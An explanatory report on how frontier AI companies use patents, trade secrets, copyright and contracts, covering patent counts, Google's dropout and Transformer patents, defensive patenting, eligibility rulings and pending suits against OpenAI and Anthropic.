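# Intellectual property strategy in frontier AI: patents, trade secrets and licensing in competition and safety

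## What can an AI company own, and by which rights?

Intellectual property law gives people and companies rights over intangible things such as inventions, texts and confidential know-how. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, produce many such things. To build a model, a company designs an architecture (the plan of a neural network's layers and connections), gathers training data, and runs a training method that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. It also develops safety methods, which are techniques for making a model less harmful or for testing, monitoring or limiting it, and keeps its evaluation results. Its intellectual property strategy is its choice of which of these to patent, keep secret, license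 (allow others to use, with or without payment or conditions) or give away.

No single right covers a whole AI system. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, has no intellectual property statute written for AI, so lawyers decide which existing right fits each component of a system, as the law firm Sidley Austin explains in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). The most important rights are patents, trade secrets, copyright and contract.

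### Patents and trade secrets

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. Governments grant patents in return for publication of how the invention works. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) grants them for processes, machines and materials that are new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person in the field. The right usually lasts 20 years from the filing date if the owner keeps paying fees. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) reproduced a schedule on which these fees came to $12,600 for a large company over the life of one US patent. A US patent has no force abroad, so a company that wants protection elsewhere must apply there too. According to USPTO's *Patents*, a patent does not entitle owners to use their own inventions, so a company that patents an improvement to somebody else's patented method still needs the other owner's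 permission to use that improvement.

USPTO (2022) calls the patent bargain a quid pro quo, in which the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to carry it out without undue experimentation. In *Ex parte Allen*, the office's appeal board rejected AI claims because the application disclosed neither the algorithm nor how the scores were generated. The board did not reject the claims in *Ex parte Kirti*, where the applicant had identified the type of model, its training inputs and outputs, and the training method. A company seeking a patent can keep its training data secret, but it must disclose how the model works and how it was trained.

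A court will invalidate a patent if it finds that the invention was already known, obvious or too abstract to qualify (a frequent problem for software), or that the patent does not explain it adequately. A patent also needs a human inventor. Chambers warns that there may be no valid inventor if an AI system proposed the experiments and produced the solution without a person conceiving it. This rule is a problem for companies whose own models do part of their research.

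Mayer Brown's *Protecting AI Assets and Outputs with IP Strategies in a Changing World* (2025) points out that trade secret law has no such requirement, and that ownership follows from lawful possession of the information, regardless of who or what produced it. According to the trade secret guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the information must not be generally known in its field, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Protection requires no application and has no fixed term. It can cover bare numbers, abstract methods and even records of failed experiments, which would save a rival from repeating them.

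Trade secret law forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing a secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. Improper means include theft and bribery but not reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by examining it) or independent derivation, both of which the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) expressly exclude. Departing employees may generally take their skills and experience with them, but not their employer's specific secrets. Two companies can hold the same secret without either wronging the other, but if one publishes it, both lose it. Trade secrets are not registered, so a company that sues has to prove that it had one.

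A patent binds even a rival who made the same invention independently and without knowing of the patent, but it requires the company to disclose the invention. A trade secret requires no disclosure and may last indefinitely, but it does not protect against a rival who obtains the same information by honest means. A company cannot hold both rights in the same information once the patent office has published it, but it can use them for different parts of a system. Chambers describes it as common practice for developers to patent selected technical improvements and keep the data, the weights and the surrounding know-how confidential.

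### Copyright and contract

Copyright protects original expression, such as program code, manuals and diagrams. It arises without an application once a human author has written the work down, although the owner of a US work must generally register it before suing. It lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, or for 95 or 120 years when an employee writes the work for an employer. It forbids copying and adaptation, subject to exceptions such as fair use, a US doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. It does not cover ideas, procedures or methods of operation, so it does not stop a rival from implementing a published architecture in its own code.

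Copyright requires a human author, and this creates the largest gap in the law for AI companies. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court refused copyright in a picture said to be the work of a machine alone. The law firm Finnegan reported in March 2026 that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case. Model weights are also produced automatically, and as of mid-2026, according to Chambers, no US decision had squarely established copyright in them.

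Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that courts will probably refuse copyright in model weights because nobody at the company picks the individual numbers, and because the numbers are functional, being the procedure by which the model turns inputs into outputs. Copyright does protect object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program, which people cannot read either. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two on the ground that object code, unlike weights, is a translation of something a programmer wrote. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether developers' choices of data, algorithm and settings amount to authorship. The case against copyright seems stronger in the United States, mainly because the objection that weights are functional would still apply even if a court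 accepted the developer as author.

A developer could also argue that the weights are a compressed copy of training data in which it owns rights. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company will do so, because authors and publishers make the same argument when they sue AI companies. Courts have so far split on it. *World Map Copyright Cases* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) records that a Munich court found reproducible song lyrics in OpenAI's models, while the High Court in London found no infringing copy in a case against the image-model company Stability AI, because there was no proof that the model stored one.

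European law may also protect model weights through its database right, which lasts 15 years and covers makers who invest substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a legal blog post from January 2024, argues that weights qualify. However, the EU's Court of Justice counts money spent on collecting existing material but not on creating it. According to the post, weights meet this test because they restructure information already in the training data. That strains the court's distinction, since training produces new numbers. Only makers based in the EU can claim the right, so it would do little for American developers.

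Contracts fill many of these gaps because they can restrict the use of things that no other right covers, for as long as their terms provide. AI companies use confidentiality agreements with staff and partners, and terms of use with customers. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a customer posts a model's answers online, a stranger who collects them is not bound by the terms of use. Some US courts also refuse to enforce terms that merely give a claimant the equivalent of a copyright it doesn't hold. Genius, a song lyrics website, lost on this ground when it sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use.

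### Which rights fit which assets

The table shows how the four rights apply to an AI company's main assets, mostly under US law. "Unsettled" marks points that courts have not clearly resolved.

| Asset | Patent | Trade secret | Copyright | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Possible for a specific system or method | Yes, while unpublished | Code and written descriptions, not the design | Yes |
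| Training method | Possible | Yes, while unpublished | Code and documentation only | Yes |
| Weights | Unlikely: bare numbers do not qualify | Yes, unless the company releases them | Unsettled, probably none in the US; EU database right also unsettled | Yes with customers and partners; unsettled for weights that anyone can download |
| Training data | Unlikely | Yes, for data or selections that are not public | Thin: an original selection or arrangement, plus any texts the company wrote | Yes |
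| System prompt | Unlikely for the text | Unsettled where users can extract it | Possible if long and original; unlikely if short and functional | Yes |
| Safety method | Possible, on the same terms as a training method | Yes, while unpublished | Code and documentation only | Yes |
| Evaluation results | Unlikely for results; possible for a new way of testing | Yes, while unpublished | The written report, not the findings | Yes |

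The law has no separate category for safety, so it treats a safety method like any other technique. The entry for system prompts reflects a lawsuit by OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, against its competitor Doximity over queries intended to make the assistant reveal its instructions. The defendants argued that something anyone can obtain by asking is not a secret. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade secret claim, according to the law firm Steptoe, so the court never ruled on the point. The contract claim survived a motion to dismiss.

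A company can protect nearly everything in the table as a trade secret until it publishes the information or somebody extracts it. Patents and copyright give the weakest protection to weights and data, on which companies spend enormous sums.

### An example: a cheaper training method

Suppose a company discovers how to train a model of a given quality at half the usual cost. It could patent the method, keep it secret or publish it.

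If an AI company files for a patent on a training method, its rivals can read the method once the patent office publishes it. They may not use it without permission, but the company will struggle to know whether they do, because training happens inside private data centres and the finished model may carry no trace of the method. For this reason, Steptoe recommends patents for functions that outsiders can observe and sees secrecy as better suited to the hidden parts of a model. Chemical manufacturers face the same difficulty and may keep process improvements secret where courts give patent owners little power to demand evidence, according to Mondaq (2017). US courts give owners considerable power to do so and can order a defendant to produce its training records, but the owner first needs grounds to sue. A US patent also does not forbid a training run in another country. The 20-year term may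 mean little as well, since the patent process often outlasts the commercial life of the technology, as Wright observes in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*.

Secrecy hides how a method works, but rivals may still infer that it exists. If the company cuts its prices, for example, they can guess that it has a cheaper method and look for it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses*, public use of a secret invention alerts competitors that the problem has a solution. The company loses its advantage when rivals find the method or it leaks. Misuse is also hard to detect, because anyone using a stolen method will hide it. A rival may also discover the method independently and patent it, leaving the original inventor to rely on whatever defence the law gives to earlier users.

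Publishing a method gives it to everyone at once. There is no infringement to detect, and the company's cost advantage lasts only until rivals put the method into practice. In exchange, nobody else can patent the published method, and the company gains in reputation. According to Calvin and Leung, Apple began publishing machine-learning research in 2017, after its secrecy had made it hard to recruit researchers. A company can also patent a method and publish it, but it has to file for the patent first, because publishing first forfeits the patent in most countries outside the United States, according to FindLaw's *Patent Overview*.

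Whether a patent or secrecy is worth more to the company depends on how long rivals would need to find the method themselves and how easily the company could catch them using it. If they would need two years, secrecy is worth up to two years of lower costs. A patent could be worth more, since it would still bind them after that. But if the company cannot detect infringement, a patent is worse than secrecy, because it discloses the method to competitors who can use it unnoticed. For training methods, infringement looks more likely to go undetected than to be caught.

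### Competition and safety

Such decisions can protect the leading developers from competition, for example when one of them keeps a cheaper training method secret and challengers' costs stay high. They can also speed or slow the spread of methods that make AI safer. If a company does not share a way to detect dangerous behaviour, other developers' models are less safe than they could be.

One choice about intellectual property can affect both competition and safety because the techniques that matter to each overlap. A method that trains a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product and may also make it less likely to cause harm, so a company that withholds the method keeps both benefits from others. Even a distinct safety method may depend on details of the architecture or training data that the company wants to hide. If the company patents a safety method, everyone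 can read it, but competitors may need permission to use it.

Terms of use also link competition and safety, because they often forbid customers both to build competing models and to use the model for harm. Both prohibitions rest partly on the same doubtful claim to own the weights and outputs. Henderson and Lemley would welcome the failure of the ban on competing models but regret some of the consequences for the ban on harmful use. A ruling that no copyright exists in weights would make it easier to compete with the leading companies, but it would also remove one of the few legal means a developer has against misuse of a model it has released.

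## What do the leading AI companies patent, and why?

The companies best known for frontier models own few of the world's AI patents. US grants in G06N, the patent class that covers neural networks and machine learning, rose from 426 in 2008 to more than 32,000 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026). Large technology companies, electronics makers, carmakers and banks received many of these patents, while OpenAI and Anthropic received very few.

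### Who holds AI patents

A count of AI patents depends heavily on what it includes. A granted patent is a right that its owner can enforce, while an application is a request that the office may refuse or narrow. A patent family is a group of filings, often in several countries, for one invention. The table gives one count of each kind:

- The grants come from Harrity Patent Analytics' *The AI Patent 100 List* (2026). They cover US patents only, but define AI broadly enough to include driverless cars and robots.
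- The applications come from IFI Claims' *Inventing AI* (2026) and cover all kinds of AI, again in the United States only.
- The families come from WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026). They cover the whole world but only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content.

| Company | US AI patents granted in 2025 | US AI applications in 2025 | Generative AI families worldwide, 2014–2025 |
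|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | 1,057 | 671 | 1,083 |
| IBM | 840 | 460 | 821 |
| Amazon | 620 | not given | under 350 |
| Microsoft | 617 | 585 | 865 |
| Nvidia | 374 | 401 | 497 |
| Tencent | 240 | not given | 2,702 |
| Huawei | 239 | not given | 472 |
| Baidu | 177 | not given | 1,902 |
| Meta | 57 | not given | under 350 |
| OpenAI | under 50 | 27 | 35 filings |
| Anthropic | under 50 | 7 | not given |

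The figures for OpenAI conflict. WIPO counts 35 in total worldwide as of late 2025, while IFI Claims counts 35 applications worldwide in that year alone. Both figures are tiny compared with Google's. All the counts lag behind the research because patent offices usually keep applications confidential for about 18 months.

Samsung received the most US AI patents in 2025, with 1,082, narrowly ahead of Google. IBM led in 2023 with 1,211 to Google's 870, according to Law360's *IBM Gained Most AI Patents By Far In 2023* (2024). Meta's total fell from 172 in 2023 to 91 in 2024, according to Harrity's *2025 Artificial Intelligence Patent 100 List* (2025), and it fell again to 57 in 2025. Meta released some of the most widely used open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in those years, so its patent count is a poor guide to its research.

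### Why Chinese and American counts are hard to compare

WIPO counts roughly 56,000 generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025, of which over 43,000 came from inventors in China. But Chinese applicants file most of their patents only at home. Only about 9% of all the families published in 2025 covered two or more jurisdictions. Filing abroad is expensive, so WIPO treats it as a sign that the applicant expects the invention to be valuable. Tencent has two and a half times as many generative AI families as Google, but it received less than a quarter as many US AI patents in 2025.

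The patents themselves also differ. Calvin and Leung, whose 2020 paper is the main study of AI companies' patent strategies, noted that most Chinese technology patents were then "utility models", which require a smaller inventive step, undergo lighter examination and last only 10 years. (An American "utility patent" is the ordinary 20-year kind.) The Chinese government also paid researchers to file, regardless of the invention's merit. Owners let 61% of utility models and 37% of full Chinese invention patents lapse early, compared with 15% of patents in the United States. These differences make the raw totals misleading, but the figures are several years old and cover all technologies, so they can't be used to measure by how much.

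US patent totals may understate American invention. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *Global AI Patent Surge* that US rules on what can be patented are stricter for AI than those of China, Japan and South Korea. The US might therefore refuse a patent for an invention that China would accept.

A single company's filing policy can also distort a national total. SoftBank, the Japanese investment and telecoms group, became the largest owner of generative AI patent families, with nearly 3,000, almost all filed in 2023. Those filings account for most of Japan's rise to third place among inventor locations, so the rise is not evidence of a sudden national lead in research.

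### What the newer companies patent

IFI Claims found no patents for Elon Musk's xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Lily Iacurci of IFI Claims attributed part of the gap in patenting between AI companies to a preference for trade secrets, according to IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026). The gap is also partly due to how young some of the companies are. OpenAI, for example, filed its first application only in mid-2022.

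OpenAI and Anthropic have both added to their patent portfolios by acquisition. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) lists 69 OpenAI patents and applications. OpenAI filed 49 itself, and the other 20 came from two start-ups, the chip designer Rain and the database company Rockset. Anthropic owned about 17 patent families, nearly all of them purchased, and the oldest came from IBM. PatentVest identified only one family that Anthropic had filed itself, on an AI agent that operates a computer's interface. This seems inconsistent with the eight applications that IFI Claims counted for 2025, although several applications can belong to one family.

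PatentVest, which sells patent analysis, concludes that OpenAI patents products rather than model architecture, pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Much of the portfolio fits this description. OpenAI filed for a patent on its Canvas writing tool three days before releasing it. It also tried to patent a way of reusing work on repeated prompts that includes the 50% discount customers receive.

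The claim about pretraining is wrong, though. In August 2024 OpenAI received US patent 12,073,299, whose title includes "contrastive pre-training", according to Patent Leaderboard's record for the inventor Arvind Neelakantan. The method trains a model on pairs of similar and dissimilar texts so that it learns to represent their meaning as lists of numbers, which are useful for search. OpenAI published the method in *Text and code embeddings by contrastive pre-training* (2022), months before it filed any patent application. US law gives inventors a year after publication to file, so OpenAI could still obtain the patent.

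PatentVest's list contains other training methods. One patent covers using video to teach an agent to operate a computer. A small model learns from hand-labelled recordings which clicks and keystrokes caused each change on the screen. It then labels a large amount of internet video, and a second model learns from the result. Other filings cover the training of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and a way to train a small, fast search model on the answers of a slower one. Roughly ten of the inventions on the list concern how to build or train a model.

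No published filing on the list covers the architecture of OpenAI's GPT language models, but an application on its video generator, Sora, does describe the model's design. The model cuts a video into small blocks of space and time and processes them together.

Alignment appears in at least one patent. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, a legal blog post from August 2024, reproduces a claim from US patent 11,983,488, on generating and editing text. One step is "aligning the language model based on the output text". But a method infringes a patent claim only if it includes every step listed, and this claim also requires the system to start from an empty prompt, write a text and then edit it on instruction. A rival could align a model in the same way for another purpose without infringing. OpenAI published but did not patent its best-known alignment technique, reinforcement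 learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The list includes a few filings on safety tools such as content filters.

OpenAI mostly patents features that outsiders can see, and some training methods for specialised models. This is roughly what one would expect, because infringement inside a rival's data centre is hard to detect. Filings from the last 18 months could change this pattern.

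IPKat also noted that OpenAI was obtaining patents quickly. Nine of the eleven filings then public had already been granted, some within ten months, when three to five years is common. IPKat inferred that OpenAI wanted to be able to enforce its patents or bargain with them. OpenAI has since pledged to use them only defensively.

### Google's patents on dropout and the Transformer

Google owns patents on two of the most widely used methods in modern AI. One is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some of a network's units for each training example. This keeps units from relying too much on particular other units, so the network performs better on data it has not seen. The inventors described it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). Google received a US patent on it in August 2016, *System and method for addressing overfitting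 in a neural network* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2016), and another in the same family in 2021. The opening of the first claim, in RPX's patent database, refers to a network with many layers, without limiting what it is used for. The digital rights group EFF warned that Google could bar everyone else from using dropout until 2032.

The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, uses "attention" to weigh how much each part of a text matters to every other part. Google filed its first patent application for the design on 23 May 2017, according to the European Patent Office's record (2023), and its researchers published *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) the following month. The US patent, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), followed three years later, and a Canadian one in 2023.

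The Transformer patent would be easier to enforce than the dropout patent in one respect. Dropout is used only during training, but a model keeps its Transformer architecture afterwards, and anyone can inspect that architecture in an open-weight model. However, the patent's abstract describes a network with an encoder, which reads the input, and most chatbots now run on "decoder-only" Transformers, which have no encoder. Google applied separately for a patent on that variant, in *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Goodrich and colleagues, 2020), so it is uncertain how many of today's models the original patent covers.

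Google is not known to have sued anyone over either method. It may have raised the patents in private negotiations, which would leave no public record. Its competitors have built an industry on the Transformer, and Google's patent has not visibly slowed them. Spokespeople for Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind said in 2018 that they held such patents defensively and did not intend to start disputes over them.

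### Why companies patent heavily and publish freely

In 2014 Google, Amazon and Facebook urged the US Supreme Court to make abstract software patents harder to obtain, while accumulating software patents themselves. Microsoft held more US machine-learning patents than anyone else between 2000 and 2015, but it also gave away a lot of code. Calvin and Leung set out to explain this behaviour.

The leading AI companies say they hold patents mainly for defense, to deter lawsuits by threatening to countersue. Suppose company A sues company B over a machine-learning patent. B can look for any patent of its own that A's products might infringe, in AI or in anything else. If A also sells phones, advertising and cloud services, B will probably find one. Both then face years of legal costs and the risk of losing products, so A does better not to sue. A company that dislikes software patents may therefore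 still need thousands of them. Google's senior patent counsel, Suzanne Michel, called this arrangement "mutually assured destruction" in 2013 and said that a company could not opt out of it.

Deterrence depends on having patents before a dispute begins. Google bought Motorola for $12 billion in 2011, largely for its smartphone patents, when smartphone litigation was already under way. Calvin and Leung suggest that an earlier purchase might have prevented some of the lawsuits. The same reasoning may explain why Anthropic bought old IBM patents. A young company cannot file a patent dated 2016, but it can buy one, and an older patent is harder to invalidate because less earlier work counts against it.

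Publication also helps with recruitment, and giving tools away can attract paying customers. Google hoped that developers who used its free TensorFlow software would rent its cloud computers to run it. A company can both patent a method and publish it, because publication does not weaken the threat of a countersuit. It can also attach conditions to what it gives away. Facebook, for example, tried to withdraw the licence for React, its free web-development software, from anyone who sued it over patents, but dropped the plan after developers objected.

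Calvin and Leung acknowledge that defensive patenting does not protect against non-practising entities, which earn their money by licensing patents or suing over them. These entities make no products, so a countersuit has nothing to target. The threat of a countersuit is also weaker against a company with few products, whatever its size.

### Calvin and Leung's three scenarios in 2026

Calvin and Leung described three possible futures, as illustrations and not forecasts. Open research might continue while companies hold patents for defense. Lawsuits might break out and lead companies to keep their research secret. Or companies might share their patents through pools, which license the patents of several owners together.

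The mutual deterrence in the first scenario has largely held. Owners asserted G06N patents in only 53 suits filed in US district courts in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, on subjects as varied as detecting vaping and analysing heart scans. The patent lawyer who wrote the article expects far more suits within a few years, as happened with smartphones. In one early case that fits the gap in deterrence, the University of Tennessee's licensing arm sued Anthropic over neural-network patents in July 2026 (Ritti, *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents*, 2026).

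Deterrence has held up better than openness. The patent lawsuits have not come, but companies have become more secretive. In the second scenario, they stop publishing because a rival might patent the next step or use a paper as evidence of infringement. Commercial rivalry seems a better explanation than fear of patents. OpenAI once published much of its research, but WIPO infers from its small patent portfolio that it now relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. If rivalry is the main cause, weakening patents would do little to make the leading companies publish again.

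The third scenario has begun, on a limited scale. Calvin and Leung had named IBM, with its many patents and struggling core business, as a company that might start a patent war. In April 2026 IBM instead helped to found the Shared AI License Foundation, whose members license some AI patents to each other. IBM supplies about 60% of those patents, according to *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026). Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic also joined, but Google, OpenAI and Nvidia did not.

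## Can patents shut rivals out?

How much IBM and its partners gave up by licensing patents to each other depends on what they could have won by enforcing those patents in court. To make a rival stop using an invention, an owner needs a patent that survives a legal challenge, evidence that the rival uses the invention, and the means to withstand a countersuit. The owner must then persuade a judge to order the rival to stop, because courts usually award money instead. No patent owner is publicly known to have done all of this against a developer of frontier models.

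### Holding a patent that a court will uphold

A company accused of infringing a software patent will often argue that the patent is invalid because it covers only an abstract idea. The leading case is *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), on patents for using a computer as a trusted middleman that checks whether both sides of a trade can pay before the trade goes through. The US Supreme Court applied a two-step test. A court first asks whether the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what it covers, are directed to an abstract idea. If they are, the court asks whether the claims add an "inventive concept", meaning more than an instruction to carry out the idea with ordinary technology. The Court held Alice's patent claims invalid because middlemen were an old feature of finance and using an ordinary computer added nothing inventive.

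In 2025 the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, ruled for the first time on how this test applies to machine learning, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025). Recentive owned patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations show in which areas. It argued that its models kept learning as new data arrived. The court replied that all machine learning works this way, and that applying established methods to a new kind of data is not a patentable invention. It did not rule out patents that disclose an improvement to the models themselves, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025.

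*Recentive* therefore threatens patents on applying AI more than patents on building it. A claim to training a standard network on hospital records is vulnerable to invalidation, while a claim to a new way of training any network may survive. Companies that develop core methods are the most likely to own patents on building AI.

The US patent office has meanwhile become more willing to grant AI patents. In November 2025 it made *Ex parte Desjardins* a binding precedent for its own staff, according to Holland & Knight's *Top Section 101 Patent Eligibility Stories of 2025* (2025). The case concerned a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on a new task without losing its skill at earlier ones. The office accepted this as an improvement to the model itself. Fuga (2026) writes in *Beyond Section 101* that the office now grants well-documented AI patents more readily, while the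 Federal Circuit remains sceptical. He thinks neither Congress nor the Supreme Court is likely to resolve this split soon. The growing stock of AI patents may therefore include many that would fail in court.

The vast majority of concluded lawsuits over machine-learning patents ended in a settlement, a voluntary withdrawal or a ruling that the patent was invalid, according to Bloomberg Government. Patent owners do better before the patent office's appeal board, where they usually win at least in part. When the board reviews a granted patent at a challenger's request, it usually considers whether the invention was new and not obvious, but not whether it was abstract. Abstractness therefore seems to be the main weakness of these patents.

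OpenAI has already won a case on this ground. MITII, a Californian company, owned four patents on turning a text message into a short film in which a well-known character speaks the message. An occupational therapist had developed the idea to engage children with autism, according to Ex Parte's *Mitii Inc v. Openai Global LLC*, a summary of the complaint. MITII claimed that OpenAI's Sora video app infringed the patents and that the infringement was wilful, a finding that allows a judge to triple the damages. A federal court in California held that the patents were directed to an abstract idea and lacked an inventive concept, as Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reported. The court entered judgment for OpenAI on 8 May 2026, 119 days after the case opened there, by the count in PatSnap's *MITII v. OpenAI*. MITII cannot bring the same claims against OpenAI again.

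The case ended quickly because a judge can often decide that a patent is abstract by reading it. A defendant who wants to show that earlier research anticipated an invention usually needs documents, experts and perhaps a trial. The defendant can instead ask the patent office to review the patent, which costs less. But Fuga reports that the office now refuses such requests more readily, which sends more disputes back to the courts.

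### Finding evidence inside a closed system

The owner of a valid patent still needs evidence that a rival infringed it, and such evidence is scarce when training methods are hidden. A US court will let the owner search the rival's records only if the complaint contains enough facts to make infringement plausible.

Even when a feature is visible to the public, the evidence may not be enough to prove infringement. Ex Parte points out that MITII's patents required a synthesised voice for the character, but MITII's screenshots of Sora showed a video with a written caption. Developer documentation is a better source, because AI companies explain to customers in detail how their search, memory and text-generation tools behave.

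US patent rules let an applicant keep an application open for years and add new claims that retain the original filing date, provided that the original description supports them. The applicant can wait until a rival's product is on sale, study its documentation and write claims that cover it. This is legal, and it makes old patent families more dangerous to AI companies than one would expect from their age.

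### The pending suits against OpenAI and Anthropic

The University of Tennessee Research Foundation, a nonprofit that licenses the university's inventions, sued Anthropic in Delaware in July 2026. The two patents at issue concern neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's structure and signalling. The complaint names Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and alleges that a scheduler for background tasks and a system for consolidating memory use the patented methods, according to The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents*. The foundation seeks unspecified damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement, Brittain reported for Reuters. Anthropic had not answered the complaint when the suit became public.

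The laboratory behind the patents works largely on spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. Mainstream language models do not work this way, so the outcome will depend largely on whether the judge reads the claims broadly enough to cover software that only loosely resembles the brain.

This suit may not have been the first patent case against Anthropic, although press reports called it that. GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP* lists a Delaware patent case from October 2025 with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among the parties.

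Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI in eastern Texas on 31 August 2026 over five patents, which it traces to filings from 2011. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* describes the patents. Two cover searches and recommendations that adapt to a user's past behaviour. A third covers writing text to suit interests inferred from that behaviour. The fourth covers letting a user adjust how much chance influences the choice of words. The fifth covers representing documents and a query as vectors (lists of numbers) and returning the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's.

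Many Worlds relies heavily on OpenAI's documented controls, such as the settings for how relevant a search result must be. The patent office issued two of the five patents in May 2025, when ChatGPT had been on sale for years, so the owner had time to write their claims with OpenAI's products in view, though it is not established that it did. Many Worlds wants royalties for past and future use, extra damages for wilful infringement and an injunction. In its complaint, it already argues that the patents are not abstract, anticipating OpenAI's defence. That defence can succeed in Texas. In March 2026 a judge in the same district threw out a frequent plaintiff's patent on random online chats because it covered an abstract idea, according to Holland & Knight's *Eastern District of Texas Tosses Random Chat's "Random Chat" Patent* (2026).

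The broadest claims come from Flinn AI Technologies, a Texas company that sued both OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* confirms that a Texas company sued over the use of attention in training Claude. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives further details, but it is a ChatGPT-written summary of the complaints and needs checking against the filings. According to the summary, both suits are in Delaware and rest on the same five patents, all issued in 2025 on applications dating back to 2015 and 2016. The patents cover repeated use of attention in a neural network, as well as reasoning, memory, search and autonomous action. Flinn alleges that both companies used the inventions without a licence or payment. Neither case has gone beyond the opening filings.

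If those dates are right, Flinn's applications came before Google's paper on the Transformer but after earlier work on attention. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) described attention for machine translation. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) applied it in several successive rounds, a few months before the earliest date Flinn is said to rely on. The patents could still be valid if their claims add something to this work, but a claim broad enough to cover every Transformer would be hard to defend.

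### Countersuits and legal bills

None of these plaintiffs is a major developer of AI models, so OpenAI and Anthropic may find nothing to countersue over. A non-practising entity that loses its case still loses the money it spent on legal costs, and it may lose the patent too. It can put less money at risk by hiring lawyers who work for a share of the winnings.

Patent suits cost defendants money even when they win, and the burden is far greater for a small company. Suppose a patent owner sues a large developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue and an entrant with $20 million. A motion to dismiss costs each defendant $200,000 and has an even chance of ending the case. If it fails, a full defence costs another $4 million. Each defendant's expected legal cost is therefore $2.2 million, which is 11% of the entrant's yearly revenue and about 0.01% of the large developer's.

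Now suppose each has a 10% chance of losing and would owe 1% of its annual revenue if it lost. The expected damages are $20 million for the large developer and $20,000 for the entrant.

| | Large developer | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Expected legal costs | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Expected damages | $20 million | $20,000 |
| Legal costs as a share of revenue | 0.011% | 11% |

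The entrant would save money by paying $1 million to settle a claim worth $20,000, because fighting it would cost even more. The large developer mostly risks damages, which grow with its sales. It can afford to fight a weak claim, and it has reason to, since a reputation for settling would attract more suits.

On the same figures, a trial win against the large developer would be worth a thousand times as much, which is why non-practising entities often prefer rich targets. Smaller companies are still at risk, because a patent owner can collect settlements from several of them without going to trial. In May 2026, one entity sued five companies that make AI tools for transcription and customer service over a single neural-network patent (Weld, 2026, *5 AI Cos. Sued Over Neural Network Patent In Delaware*).

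An entrant would be in an even worse position if a leading developer sued it. It would probably have few patents to countersue with, so it would lack the deterrent that protects large companies from each other. In medical AI, Finnegan's *Heartflow Accuses Rival of Building Competing AI Heart Tech on Stolen Secrets* (2026) reports that Heartflow, which analyses heart scans, has sued its competitor Cleerly, alleging that it infringed six patents and built products on stolen secrets. Cleerly calls the allegations baseless. No frontier model developer is known to have brought such a case against a smaller competitor.

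### Winning an injunction

Damages raise a rival's costs but leave it in business. To shut the rival out, the patent owner needs an injunction, a court order to stop using the invention. Before 2006, US courts granted permanent injunctions in over 90% of cases where the owner had proved infringement of a valid patent, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The Supreme Court ended this practice in *eBay v. MercExchange*. An owner must now show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money cannot make up for it, that the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. If the owner fails, a court may let the infringer continue in return for a royalty.

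Patent owners who compete with the infringer still tend to win injunctions under this test. In *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay*, Seaman (2016) counted district court decisions from 2006 to 2013. Courts granted only about 16% of the injunctions requested by patent assertion entities, which don't practise their patents and whose main business is enforcing them. Other owners got about 80% of the injunctions they requested. A company that only wants licence fees finds it hard to argue that money would not compensate it for the infringement.

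Few patent owners are both willing and able to exclude a frontier developer. A rival developer could plausibly win an injunction, but suing would expose its own products to a countersuit. A non-practising entity has no products to expose, but it will probably get money rather than an injunction.

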